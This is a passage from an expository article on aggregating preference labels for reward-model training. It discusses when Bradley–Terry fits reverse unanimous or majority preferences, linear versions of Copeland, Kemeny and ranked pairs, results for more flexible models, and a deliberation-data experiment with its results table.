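Suppose θ must have length 1. If it points in the voter's direction, it orders every pair correctly and has a loss of 1.98. If θ is (1, 0), it ranks B above C, contrary to the only voter's preference, but the loss is just 1.32 because A scores much further ahead of the other two. B and C have such similar features that ordering them correctly hardly lowers the loss. The θ with the lowest loss is very close to (1, 0) and makes the same mistake.

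Ge and colleagues set no limit on θ, but disagreement between voters keeps it bounded. If some voters prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large gap between the two rewards in either direction fits one group's preferences badly. The disagreement also forces the model to fit some comparisons less well in order to fit others better.

Ge and colleagues give an argument for cleaning. They prove that fitting to majority labels reproduces the majority ranking if the majority preferences contain no cycle and some θ can produce that ranking.

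### Majorities alone are not enough

If no θ can produce the majority ranking, a rule has to reverse at least one majority. A rule that uses only the majority preference on each pair ignores the size of the majority, so the one it reverses may be unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that no such rule can guarantee Pareto optimality in linear social choice. The theorem covers every linear version of Copeland and Slater. Using margins doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since a linear version of Kemeny, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes among those some θ can produce, also fails.

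Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, combines majorities with a list of the unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the remaining response with the highest Copeland score and checking whether some θ could put it there while keeping the places already filled and every unanimous preference. If not, it tries the response with the next highest score. Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The rule returns the majority ranking whenever some θ can produce it. However, it fails reinforcement, which the linear version of Kemeny satisfies.

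The procedure needs at least one θ that satisfies all the unanimous preferences. Such a θ always exists if every voter ranks by a weighted sum of the features, but real annotators may not rank this way.

Under the same assumption, a linear version of ranked pairs would also respect unanimous preferences. It would lock arrows from the largest margin down, skipping any that no θ could satisfy together with those already locked. Unanimous arrows have the largest possible margin, so they come first, and the rule would never skip one because any voter's own weights satisfy them all. This advantage disappears with one call per pair, because every verdict is then unanimous.

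### More flexible models and better-spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, even when the voters' own preferences are linear. They construct violations for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the size of the weights. Three voters and two features are enough. They add so many responses that the model has no spare flexibility, then place two responses very close together and have every voter prefer the one that the fitted model ranks lower.

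The number of responses the counterexample needs grows with the model's complexity. For polynomials of degree d, it is d(d + 1) + 2, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, the construction uses about 1.5 billion responses. The proof therefore doesn't show that a large network would fail on a dataset of ordinary size, though smaller counterexamples may exist.

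Changing the data is more promising. With a linear reward, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the directions are spread uniformly and all the lengths are equal, the fitted reward agrees with every unanimous preference, as long as at least two voters have different directions. This holds even for comparisons that aren't in the data, so it covers new responses.

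This works because the data is symmetric, which makes each voter's loss depend only on the length of θ and on how closely θ points in that voter's direction. Suppose every voter prefers a certain change to a response, but θ doesn't score the change as an improvement. We can tilt θ toward that change without altering its length, which brings it closer to every voter's direction and lowers every voter's loss. So the original θ wasn't the best fit.

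Both conditions are necessary in the sense that uniform directions can still fail if the lengths are unequal. The lengths are easy to equalise by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting new comparisons. One model's responses to the same prompt probably differ in a few typical ways, such as word count and amount of detail, so the directions in an ordinary dataset will be far from uniform.

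Even ideal data don't guarantee that the rewards follow the majority ranking, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that they should follow it. If 51% of voters share one direction and 49% another, following the majority means ignoring the 49% completely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse which group is ignored. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two directions.

### A test on deliberation data

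Nasipuri and colleagues enforce the majorities directly instead of hoping that a loss function will preserve them. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the responses by how many majorities they lost, and delete every arrow that contradicts this order. The deleted arrows form a feedback arc set.
2. For each remaining arrow, require the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a small fixed amount.
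3. Add a separate correction to each response's linear reward so that it is always possible to meet these requirements, and make the corrections as small as possible in total.

The sorting step is Copeland's rule, which approximates Slater's rule but takes less computation. If voters submit complete rankings, Copeland's rule is Pareto optimal, so the sorting step never deletes a unanimous preference.

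Corrections belong to particular responses, so only θ can score new ones, and minimising the corrections doesn't always give the best θ. In one example, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. Minimising the corrections makes θ negative because the response at 60 is so far from the others that it dominates the result. A negative θ gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a positive θ gets two wrong. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty whenever θ alone misses a requirement.

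The test data came from an experiment on group deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of these groups and represented each statement by an embedding of 768 numbers. The table shows how often θ alone reversed a preference.

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
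| Bradley–Terry, linear | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Added cost for θ's misses | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper gives the improvement as 16.12%, which is the difference in percentage points between 17.51% and 1.39%. The method therefore removed 92% of the violations. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, which gives some idea of how common the failure that Ge and colleagues describe is in practice.

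However, the comparison favours the new method because violations are measured on the same pairs used for fitting. With at most 3,000 pairs and 768 adjustable weights in θ, a close fit is easier than it sounds. The new method also optimises almost exactly what the test measures, while the Bradley–Terry loss also accounts for minority votes. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same cleaned majorities would be a fairer baseline. Most importantly, the test doesn't show whether the new θ ranks unseen statements better.

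### From linear rewards to large networks

Linear social choice exactly describes one design used in practice, in which a language model's features are frozen and a final layer is trained to turn them into a reward. But as Halpern and colleagues note, developers often train the features too, and training can then move responses apart in feature space if the labels require it. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deep networks and transformers of fixed size.

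The results on unrestricted rewards are probably the better guide to how a large reward model behaves on the comparisons in its training data. Such a model can fit almost any set of labels if it trains for long enough, so conflict-free labels should keep pushing its rewards apart until a penalty or the end of training stops this. The Borda and Copeland results apply less directly, because most prompts in a stored dataset have only one or two comparisons and no complete set of wins to count.

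The linear results are more relevant for new responses. The network scores them with the same parameters it fitted to other comparisons, so common or large differences in the training data can outweigh rare and subtle ones, as they did in the example with B and C. We don't know how often this reverses a preference that everyone shares.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from responses that the model's features can't distinguish, and the other from preferences that no set of rewards can fit, such as cycles. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose cycles that coarser features hide. In experiments with preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number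 of features.

If richer features contain all the information in the coarser ones, the model can still produce the same rewards as before, so the best achievable loss can't get worse. In the paper's example of a three-response cycle, hiding the cycle leaves the total loss unchanged. Any increase in loss must come from imperfect fitting or from restrictions on the rewards. However, a reward model that can tell more responses apart will encounter more of the cycles in its data, so the aggregation rule will have more cycles to resolve.

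A developer can test how well a rule's order applies to new responses by setting aside some responses, along with all their comparisons, before cleaning. The developer then fits one reward model to the raw calls, one to majority labels and one to each rule's cleaned labels, and measures how often each model agrees with the judge on the held-out responses. The developer should count clear verdicts, such as 11–0, separately, because the order of two responses the judge could barely separate provides little evidence about any of the rules.
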